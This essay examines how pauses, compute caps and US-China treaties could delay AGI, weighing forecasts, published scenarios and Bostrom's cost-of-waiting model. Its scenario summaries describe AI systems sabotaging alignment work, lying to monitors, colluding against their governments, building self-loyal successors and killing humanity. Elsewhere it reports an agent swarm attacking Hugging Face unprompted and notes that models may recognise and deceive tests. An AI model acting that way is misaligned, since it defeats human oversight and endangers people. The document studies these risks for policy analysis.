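# How policy caution and alignment concerns could slow or halt the path to AGI

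## Terms, and how AGI forecasts treat policy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies are trying to build it. Most forecasts of when it will arrive start from how fast spending grows, how fast chips and methods improve, and what the resulting systems can do. But people can decide to slow the work. A company can hold back a training run, a legislature can restrict data centres, and governments can agree to stop at a set limit. To judge how much time such decisions could add, a reader needs to know a few technical terms and whether a forecaster has already allowed for the decisions.

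### The technology

An AI system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of internal numbers. Developers train the model by passing enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting those numbers to improve its output. After training, they run it, which means using it for tasks such as answering a question or writing code. Training and running a model both take computation, known as compute. Engineers count compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need almost four months at full speed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

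Researchers find better methods each year, so reaching a given capability takes less compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year. If the factor were three, a capability that takes nine units of compute to reach now would take one unit two years from now.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It is separate from capability, so a system can have much of one and little of the other.

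Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it similarly, as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Trump administration also uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, which makes some official statements sound more dramatic than they are.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, the successors do that work better, and progress speeds up. This is why many forecasters expect only a short gap between AGI and superintelligence. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the process has no single starting moment, but he still finds it useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun and humans are less and less involved.

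### Ways of slowing down

People who want less speed want different things, and public debate runs their words together.

Pacing means continuing development at a deliberately limited rate so that safety work can keep up. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on one such proposal, a "verified slowdown" in which the United States and China would develop superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Keeping to a limited rate requires a way to measure progress, and the candidate measures are still crude. In early December 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* covered a suggestion from OpenAI to track the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower figure means a better model.

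A pause is a temporary stop to some or all frontier development, with a date or a condition for resuming. A halt has no fixed end, and developers may resume only once somebody has shown the work to be safe or political leaders decide to lift the ban. Forecasters can treat a pause as a delay to AGI, but a halt may leave them with no arrival date to predict. A pause also lets unused chips, methods or data pile up. This stock, called the overhang, allows capability to jump when the pause ends, which cancels part of the delay.

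A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use in one training run. It can serve any of these aims. Legislators who raise the cap every year are pacing development, while those who freeze it may intend a halt. Capability can still grow under a frozen cap because more efficient algorithms let developers do more each year with the same number of operations. Any limit that binds several parties also needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply. Inside a company, an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access, can do part of this checking.

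Containment is society's ability to limit who builds a technology and how far it goes. Engineers also use the word for locking one AI system into a test environment, which is better called confinement. The two problems are separate, since a laboratory could perfectly confine every model it owns while rivals build the same technology elsewhere.

### Two kinds of forecast

A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 may be making a conditional or an unconditional forecast, and readers can almost never tell which from a headline. A conditional forecast assumes that nobody deliberately holds the work back, while an unconditional one accounts for everything that might affect the outcome, including laws, treaties, wars and companies having second thoughts.

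In August 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that its supplementary materials had implied its forecasts were adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were assuming they were not. It settled on forecasts conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible, because it considered these more informative than guessing how likely various levels of slowdown are. That choice is defensible, but it means the group's dates are not predictions of what will happen.

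The latest forecasts from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, dated 10 November 2026, appear in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) and cover two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. All the forecasters in the group expect this in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is what the group means by AGI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

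This was a large revision, and most of it traces to one report. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated how far Anthropic's own AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its earlier rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated that into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%. They then extrapolated in several ways:

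- A straight-line projection of "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, gives a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027.
- The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation points to late 2027.
- Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their labour point to mid-2028.
- The group's full model, restricted to simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027.

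The agreement counts for less because so much of the input comes from a single company. Anthropic also redacted part of the METR evidence, the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He thinks the revision goes in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The writer Ramez Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from November 2026. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter pieces of real work than the famous charts imply. He adds that, at an 80% success rate, the length of task AI could do inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than those charts would predict. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead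 (2026) of the AI Futures Project had already said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that one of the charts he criticises, METR's task-length chart, was a method with huge weaknesses, and they preferred estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. But the doubling that METR found at Anthropic was measured on a capability index built from benchmarks, so Naam's objection still applies. METR's own staff partly concede the problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

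The group's forecasts have also shifted repeatedly, which is another reason to treat its dates as uncertain. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI (the date by which he gave it a 50% chance) was around 2070 in 2018, 2027 by the end of 2022, and December 2030 when the piece was written. Eli Lifland's was then January 2035. By April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Newspapers often confuse the median with the mode, the single most likely year, which tends to be earlier because the later possible dates are spread over decades. In the scenario *AI 2027*, for instance, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used 2027 as their modal year, but their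 medians were somewhat later.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) between 20 April and 11 May. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The question does not exclude the effects of policy, so if a treaty stopped AGI from being built before 2100, the answer would be no.

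The median expert gave 80%. Assuming that it does happen, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and a median year of 2047. So the much-quoted 2050 is conditional too, on AGI arriving at all this century. Multiplying through by 0.8 gives the experts about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which places the all-told median somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is rough, since medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly.)

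The survey closed half a year before the METR report, but by then another of the panel's forecasts already looked too low. Experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. On 8 May 2026, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and also found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic.

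Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also produces unconditional forecasts, because its questions resolve on what happens, whatever the cause. Company leaders tend not to say whether their estimates allow for delays caused by policy. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he had thought five to ten years possible. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five groups of forecasters, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none looked especially reliable.

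### Joining the two

A little algebra connects the conditional and the unconditional forecast. Let F(t) be the probability that AGI arrives by year t if nobody brakes. Let b be the probability that somebody does brake, and d the number of years the brake adds. Then

P(AGI by t) = (1 − b)·F(t) + b·F(t − d)

With probability 1 − b there is no brake, and the chance of AGI by year t is F(t). With probability b a brake delays AGI by d years, so it arrives by year t only if it would otherwise have arrived by year t − d.

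With invented values of F(2030) = 0.5, F(2027) = 0.2, b = 0.3 and d = 3, the world without a brake contributes 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and the world with one contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, for a total of 0.41. A 30% chance of a three-year delay therefore lowers the probability of AGI by 2030 from 50% to 41%. The reduction is always b × [F(t) − F(t − d)], so a brake lowers the probability of AGI by year t only to the extent that AGI would otherwise have been likely to arrive in the d years before it.

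The brake's length and probability cannot be found by using the AI Futures Project's number for F and the institute's number for P. If F is already at least 0.35 at the start of 2028, the brake would have to last more than eleven years and be at least about 43% likely to bring P down to the experts' 20% by 2039. That minimum assumes that F stays at 0.35 until 2039. If F rises to 0.9 by then, the brake has to be at least about 78% likely. It would be odd to read such a long and probable brake into the panel's answers, since the definitions differ somewhat and much of the gap is probably disagreement about the technology itself. The institute's own figures should not be used as F either, because panellists who expect regulation have already lowered their answers to account for it.

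The formula also leaves out a lot. A permanent halt has no finite d, so F(t − d) drops to zero, the example gives 0.35 for 2030, and the probability of AGI can never rise above 0.7. Some brakes fail because companies evade them or governments repeal them. If half of them had no effect, the effective b would be 0.15 and the probability for 2030 would be 0.455. The formula also treats d as a single number, but estimates of it vary widely, and an overhang would shrink it.

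b and F are also linked. Fast progress produces alarming events, which lead to brakes, so a brake may be most likely in the scenarios where AGI is close. The formula would then understate the brake's effect. But fast progress also leaves legislators and diplomats less time to act.

The formula's biggest problem with current forecasts is that it delays every arrival by d years, including arrivals that come before the brake begins. Suppose the brake is a complete stop that begins in 2028, and let F(2028) be 0.3, another invented figure. The braked case then contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0.06, and the total for 2030 rises to 0.44. The problem is much larger with the AI Futures Project's real numbers. If top-expert AI has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 when nobody slows down, a brake that first takes effect at the start of 2028 has the same chance of coming too late to delay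 it.

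## Published scenarios in which AI progress is slowed or halted

Several groups have written scenarios, which describe one possible future step by step, to try to work out who would slow AI progress, on what evidence, and what rivals would do in the meantime. A probability and a number of years don't include these details. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which millions of people have read, including US Vice President Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox on the Effective Altruism Forum. The delays in these scenarios and plans range from four months to twenty years, and some have no fixed end.

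### A slowdown of four months

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. By then OpenBrain has used each generation of its AI to help build the next. Its newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

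In the AI 2027 scenario, an older model that monitors Agent-4 finds that adding random noise to it improves its work on some alignment tasks, almost as if it had been using its abilities to sabotage them. Probes of its internal activity also repeatedly detect signs of deception and takeover plans. OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve the system, but the leadership hesitates because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company executives and government officials to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4.

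The committee splits 6–4 in both endings. In the slowdown ending the majority votes to slow down and reassess, and events then move quickly:

- In October 2027 OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies communicate, so that they have to write to each other in English. Outside researchers question isolated copies and catch them in contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to older models and trains Safer-1, a weaker system whose reasoning humans can read.
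- In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies. OpenBrain buys most of their compute, and its share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%.
- By December the lead over DeepCent has gone. China wants a mutual slowdown, and diplomats discuss switching chips off under inspection or fitting them with tamper-resistant monitors. Neither government trusts the other, and they agree on nothing.
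- Between January and April 2028 OpenBrain builds three more Safer models, using each to help align the next. Safer-4, in April, is a superintelligence.

The AIs negotiate the deal with China in July. DeepCent's model privately admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray the Chinese government in return for a share of the resources in space. The two systems draft a public treaty that also secretly enforces their private bargain. Under the treaty, they design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to uphold it, and both countries gradually replace their chips with ones that can run only Consensus-1. The treaty divides power between the two sides but does not delay superintelligence, which already exists.

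In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs without addressing their cause, and Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself. China offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development, but the President sees no reason to stop while America is winning. The two countries' AIs strike a sham peace in 2029 and kill almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

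In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending, a delay of four months. Agent-4 multiplies the speed of AI research by 70, and its replacement in the slowdown ending, Safer-1, still multiplies it by 20. The slowdown doesn't delay AGI if OpenBrain's claim is accepted, because the company announces in July 2027 that it has achieved AGI, three months before the vote on whether to slow down.

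Most of the difference between extinction and survival comes from how OpenBrain uses the four months. Its researchers find proof that Agent-4 is lying, and the more transparent design then works almost at once. AI 2027 acknowledges that this takes optimistic assumptions about alignment, and it does not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan. Kokotajlo and his co-authors found that ending harder to write than the race ending because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

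*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a follow-up by Steven Veld that AI Futures Project published in January 2026, puts two American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain. In the original story, OpenBrain led other companies by three to nine months. A company with a one-month lead can hardly spend several months retraining its best model unless the government restrains its domestic rivals first.

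In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that real progress was running at 58–66% of the scenario's speed. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but they consider that figure a worse indicator. One clear miss was the prediction that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. In the scenario, going from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes most of 2027. At 65% of that speed, it would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the AI Futures Project moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

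That grade was soon out of date. By November the group's forecasters again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and the scenario has one in August of that year. The grade also covers only 2025, and nobody can yet score the leak, the committee or the vote, which matter most for a slowdown.

### A slowdown of ten years

The AI Futures Project published its second major scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It sets out "Plan A", which the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed a little to its sequel, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

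In one published scenario, several "Mythos moments" frighten the US government in the late 2020s. The name refers to Mythos, an Anthropic model that found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. Analysts warn that if the US slows down alone, China will gain the advantage, so the President proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly. China accepts, partly because it shares the fears and partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

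The two governments start by controlling chips. Few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so the governments can direct all new ones to licensed data centres that each side's auditors inspect. The governments trace existing chips through customer records and large data centres' power use, and the group estimates that they would find 98.5% of them. Companies continue to train and sell AI, but under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. Companies also have to disclose more about their work. Axios quotes Kokotajlo as wanting transparency about "everything but the model weights", the internal numbers that a thief would need to copy a model.

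In the mid-2030s the two countries stop raising the limit on AI capability, at about the level of the top human geniuses. They keep these systems in secured data centres and use them for alignment research. Once everybody is very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Alexander allows about ten years for the alignment work, but he sets this handover in 2040, which leaves closer to five. He places the intelligence explosion soon after, mainly for the sake of the story, and would be content to wait until 2100 if the aligned AIs advised it.

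The group has three reasons for not planning a longer delay from the start. Arms control agreements weaken over time. Russia, for example, suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. A country that hid the missing 1.5% of chips might use them to build a dangerous military AI after somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a university might eventually be able to train an AI that now requires a data centre the size of a city.

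Plan A would delay AGI by less than it delays superintelligence. Its genius-level systems exist by the mid-2030s, so AGI arrives perhaps five years later than it otherwise would. Life would still not feel slow, because these systems take over most white-collar work and the economy grows at double-digit or even triple-digit annual rates.

Critics have focused on the politics. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists seven ways the plan could fail, including a treaty that falls through and verification research that proves harder than expected. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half a deal because it has no decision procedures. This seems right, because both countries are supposed to raise the ceiling together, but if China considers the next model safe and America doesn't, one view has to prevail, and most of the real power lies in deciding which. A commenter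 on the announcement pointed out that Plan A leaves the AI companies in private hands, although a frightened government might take them over. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the President seizes some of the industry.

Its calendar may be the bigger problem. According to the marketing blog SmarterX, candidates in the 2028 presidential election are still arguing over five plans:

- Plan A is the verified slowdown.
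- Plan B is to fight China with an American-led coalition.
- Plan C is to spend America's lead on strong safety regulation.
- Plan D is to race with light rules.
- Plan S is to shut everything down under a global moratorium.

AI that beats top experts could well arrive before 2028 if nobody slows down, according to the AI Futures Project's own November forecast. Such systems would be near or above the level at which Plan A calls for a worldwide pause, and they would exist before those candidates had held their first vote.

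### Stopping before there is a crisis

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, asks governments to act immediately, whereas in *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* no one acts until there is a scare. In the first of its three phases, countries license large training runs and ban superintelligence, along with some of the likely routes to it, such as AI that improves other AI and AI that can break out of the environment it runs in. These measures should prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. In the second phase, countries set up international institutions to keep the ban stable among rivals. They build transformative AI, under human control, only in the third.

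The twenty years are a design target, not a forecast of how long a ban would last. *A Narrow Path* is also closer to a plan than a story, because it describes what governments should build and largely leaves out how they would come to want it.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the race to superintelligence, start from the politics in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They describe four worlds according to how governments respond:

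- In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and later use them for a coordinated halt to frontier work.
- In "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and then tries to control its development worldwide.
- "Light-Touch" is roughly the present situation, in which companies race and governments regulate little.
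- In "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow each other down by attacking, or threatening to attack, any AI project that gets too far ahead.

Barnett and Scher think that all of these except the halt carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, whether from losing control of AI, misuse, war or a permanent dictatorship. Their distinction between building the switch and ordering the halt is useful even to readers who find that view too gloomy. Governments that disagree about whether AI is dangerous could still agree to build the means of stopping it, and could then stop it much faster if they changed their minds. *AI 2027* illustrates the danger of not preparing in this way. China asks for a slowdown in both endings, but China and the United States have no verification system they both trust until superintelligence already exists.

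The institute's researchers have since drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would stay in force until developers could build superintelligence safely. Nobody can say when that will be, so the delay has no fixed length. The researchers accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under the treaty.

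### A company asks for the option

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American dates to 4 June 2026, describes three futures and then, separately, a brake.

In the first future, the trend stalls. Larger training runs might bring diminishing returns, giving AI good research judgment might require a new idea, or chips and electricity might run short. Anthropic includes this future for completeness but does not consider it likely. In the second, AI does most of the development work while humans still choose the research directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this future. Progress would be fast but uneven, because whatever AI cannot speed up becomes the new bottleneck, as human code review already has at Anthropic.

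The third future is full recursive self-improvement, in which available compute, or the speed of finding more efficient methods, determines how fast AI improves. Small faults in today's models might then compound from one generation to the next until humans lost control. Anthropic also says the models might be wise enough to halt development themselves if they could not solve alignment.

Progress is slow in only one of the three futures, because the technology reaches its limits or its supplies run out, not because anyone decides to slow down. Anthropic asks for "the option to slow or temporarily pause" so that society and alignment research can keep up. It expects it would use the option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreed rules on what starts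 a pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Anthropic doesn't specify those rules. It says it could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly change which company is in front.

Under this condition, Anthropic can continue as long as verification does not exist, so the passage commits it to very little for now. But a leading developer has said that a slowdown would probably be good if someone could make it work, which weakens the claim that the industry will always refuse one.

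### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Trigger | Who acts | What they limit | Length | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Leaked memo on a deceptive AI | Committee of company and government | Agent-4, then rival US companies | About 4 months | Aligned superintelligence, April 2028 |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | The same memo | The same committee | Almost nothing | None | Superintelligence, December 2027; extinction in 2030 |
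| *AI 2040*, Plan A | Several alarming AI advances | US and Chinese governments | Chips and AI capability | About 10 years | Aligned superintelligence, 2040 |
| *A Narrow Path* | None needed | National governments, then international bodies | Superintelligence, risky kinds of AI, large training runs | 20 years | Transformative AI under human control |
| Barnett and Scher, Off Switch and Halt | Left open | Many governments together | Frontier development | No fixed end | Left open |
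| Barnett and Scher, US National Project | Race for advanced AI | US government | Other countries' AI | Not fixed | American control, if it works |
| Barnett and Scher, Light-Touch | None | Mostly companies | Little | None | High risk of catastrophe |
| Barnett and Scher, Threat of Sabotage | A rival's project gets too far ahead | Rival states | One another's projects | As long as the threat works | Unstable, with a risk of war |
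| Anthropic's option | Left open | Frontier companies in several countries | Frontier development | Temporary | Work resumes on agreed conditions |

The long delays all require several governments to act together. A single company and its own government achieve a delay of only four months, and even that requires taking over most of the compute held by the company's domestic competitors.

### What a scenario can establish

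Lawfare uses the term "scenario scrutiny" for testing a policy by writing out in detail how it would work. The method can show that a path is consistent, meaning that each step follows from the one before, the dates fit, and nobody acts against their obvious interests just to make the plot work. It is also good at exposing gaps. A bare proposal for a US-China slowdown can leave out hidden chips, but *AI 2040* had to estimate how many there would be and how long they would take to become dangerous. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played out the events, and on comments from more than 100 people.

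*AI 2040* tells a consistent story, but it assumes that America acts wisely, as Alexander openly says, and nobody should grant that assumption. Since the scenario does require China to behave believably, it can help forecasters judge whether China would accept a good offer. They first need to know whether an American president would make one, and the scenario offers almost no evidence on that.

Nor does a scenario give a probability. A story made of steps A₁ to Aₙ has the probability

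P(story) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the chance of a step given all the earlier ones. No factor can exceed one, so each added detail lowers the total or at best leaves it unchanged. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* needs at least six things to happen: someone leaks the memo, the committee votes to slow down, researchers catch Agent-4 lying, the replacement works, DeepCent does not pull ahead, and the AIs keep their bargain. If each had an 80% chance given the ones before (an invented and generous figure), the whole story would have a chance of about 26%. Two more details at 80% would bring it down to 17%. Readers tend to feel the opposite, because a story with names, dates and a vote count is easier to imagine than a bare claim that "something slows AI down".

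A slowdown can still be likely even if each scenario containing one is unlikely, because its probability is the sum over all such separate scenarios, including those nobody has written. In the earlier formula, a scenario can suggest a value for d, the length of the delay, and a date when the brake begins. It gives only a lower bound for b, the probability of a brake, and that bound is usually too low to be much use.

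Counting scenarios doesn't show how likely an outcome is either, because scenario writers read each other's work. When the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built its scenarios of advanced AI, it convened independent experts but also sought informal feedback from existing projects such as *AI 2027*. If several scenarios depend on a US-China deal, that may show only that the idea is popular among scenario writers. They also like decisive moments, such as a vote or a treaty. A less dramatic slowdown, in which local councils refuse data centres, insurers raise their prices and courts take years over lawsuits, might well be more likely than any of the published scenarios.

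## Why some want more time, and what waiting would cost

In most of these scenarios, somebody slows AI down to let alignment research catch up. That makes sense only if researchers would use the time well and their progress would outweigh what everyone else loses by getting advanced AI later. A few philosophers and economists have tried to calculate this trade-off. Their answers range from launching at once to waiting for decades, mostly because they differ on how fast research would lower the risk and whose lives to count.

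### Why alignment might need time

Developers can't read the billions of numbers inside a trained model as a set of rules, so they don't fully know why it behaves as it does. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He added that AI as a whole was further ahead than interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

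Developers judge a model mostly by testing it, which shows only how it behaves during the test. This hardly matters with a weak model, because people soon notice its faults. A model that can recognise a test, or deceive the people running it, could pass and then behave differently. To rule that out, researchers have to understand the model's internal workings or devise tests it can't recognise as tests.

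If safety researchers need six months to find and correct a new model's faults, and a new generation appears once a year, they finish with half a year to spare. But if AI speeds up its own development and a generation takes three months, two more models will have arrived by the time they finish, and these may have different faults. AI can help with the safety work too, so that work falls further behind only if capability research speeds up more.

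Engineers in other fields also work with things they only partly understand, and they learn from accidents. But an AI system that could copy itself to other machines or resist being switched off might leave nobody able to learn from the accident. People who think the first serious failure could be unrecoverable want the research finished beforehand, while those who expect many small, survivable failures before any large one see less need to stop in advance.

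### How much time

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Two developments had persuaded him. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, largely because it was helping to build its successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worries that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

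Amodei still thinks that pausing in 2023, when an open letter called for it, would have made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers had nothing relevant to study. He compares studying those models to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from how today's models misbehave, and he believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

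According to The Indian Express, he names four uses for the time: operational excellence (roughly, making fewer mistakes in how companies train, run and guard their models), alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. He also wants the public to have more time to decide how society should use AI.

The comparison with bacteria can also be used to argue against his position. If superintelligence will differ from today's models as much as they differ from those of 2023, researchers may learn little about the systems that matter most by studying today's models for another year. A pause in 2023 could also have been used to develop inspection methods and treaties, which take years however capable the models are.

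Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared at the end of November. He argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), arguing that making the risk very small would take many years. He doesn't believe that researchers, even with AI's help, are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that good operations and moderate caution would be enough for later ones.

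Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think building superintelligence would almost certainly lead to disaster, so a short delay would only postpone it. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they want a treaty of unlimited duration that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms worldwide. They seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, and suggest that a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses could help the world through it. This would require a delay long enough for those people to be born and grow up.

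### What one year costs

Bostrom's paper is mainly about the harm that waiting could do. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. About 60 million people die each year out of some 8 billion, or 0.75%. Suppose that a successful AI would end those deaths at once and a failed one would kill everybody. Let r be the risk of failure if developers launch now, and r′ the risk if they wait a year. Launching now leaves 8 billion × (1 − r) people alive on average, and waiting leaves 7.94 billion × (1 − r′). The two are equal when

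r − r′ = 0.0075 × (1 − r′)

When the risk that everyone dies is small, delaying AGI by a year benefits people now alive only if it cuts that risk by at least about 0.75 percentage points. The required cut shrinks as the risk rises, because some of those who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway. It is about 0.7 points when the risk starts at 10%, and about 0.4 points when it starts at 50%.

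To be justified, Amodei's two-year delay would have to cut the risk by up to 1.5 percentage points. That is a small reduction for anyone who puts the risk at 10% or 20%, but an impossible one for anyone who puts it at 1%. At the current death rate, about 7% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay like Plan A's, so on these terms nobody who thinks the risk is below 7% could justify it.

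### Bostrom's model

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life and could expect about 1,400 years. Launching at once therefore raises life expectancy if

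(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that AI kills everyone. This holds for any x below 97%. If AI only extended the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% comes from a choice between launching now and never launching, in which people care only about their average number of years. Few would really bet their lives on those terms. Bostrom goes on to let developers wait while safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, and calculates the best delay:

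| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The wait should be longest when the risk is high and falls slowly. If research reduces the risk very quickly, developers soon have most of the benefit, and if it barely reduces the risk, waiting gains them little. The last column shows that Yudkowsky and Soares need to assume both near-certain doom and extremely slow progress to justify a delay of many decades. Even someone who is 99% sure of doom should wait only five years if research halves the risk every year.

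The table depends heavily on one simplification. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times the actual rate of about 0.75%. People now alive won't die at 2.5% a year until they are much older, so he overstates how many would die during a short delay. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, his equation gives a wait of eight months. Using 0.75% instead gives about eleven years. The true answer is somewhat lower, because the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, but it is much closer to ten years than to eight months.

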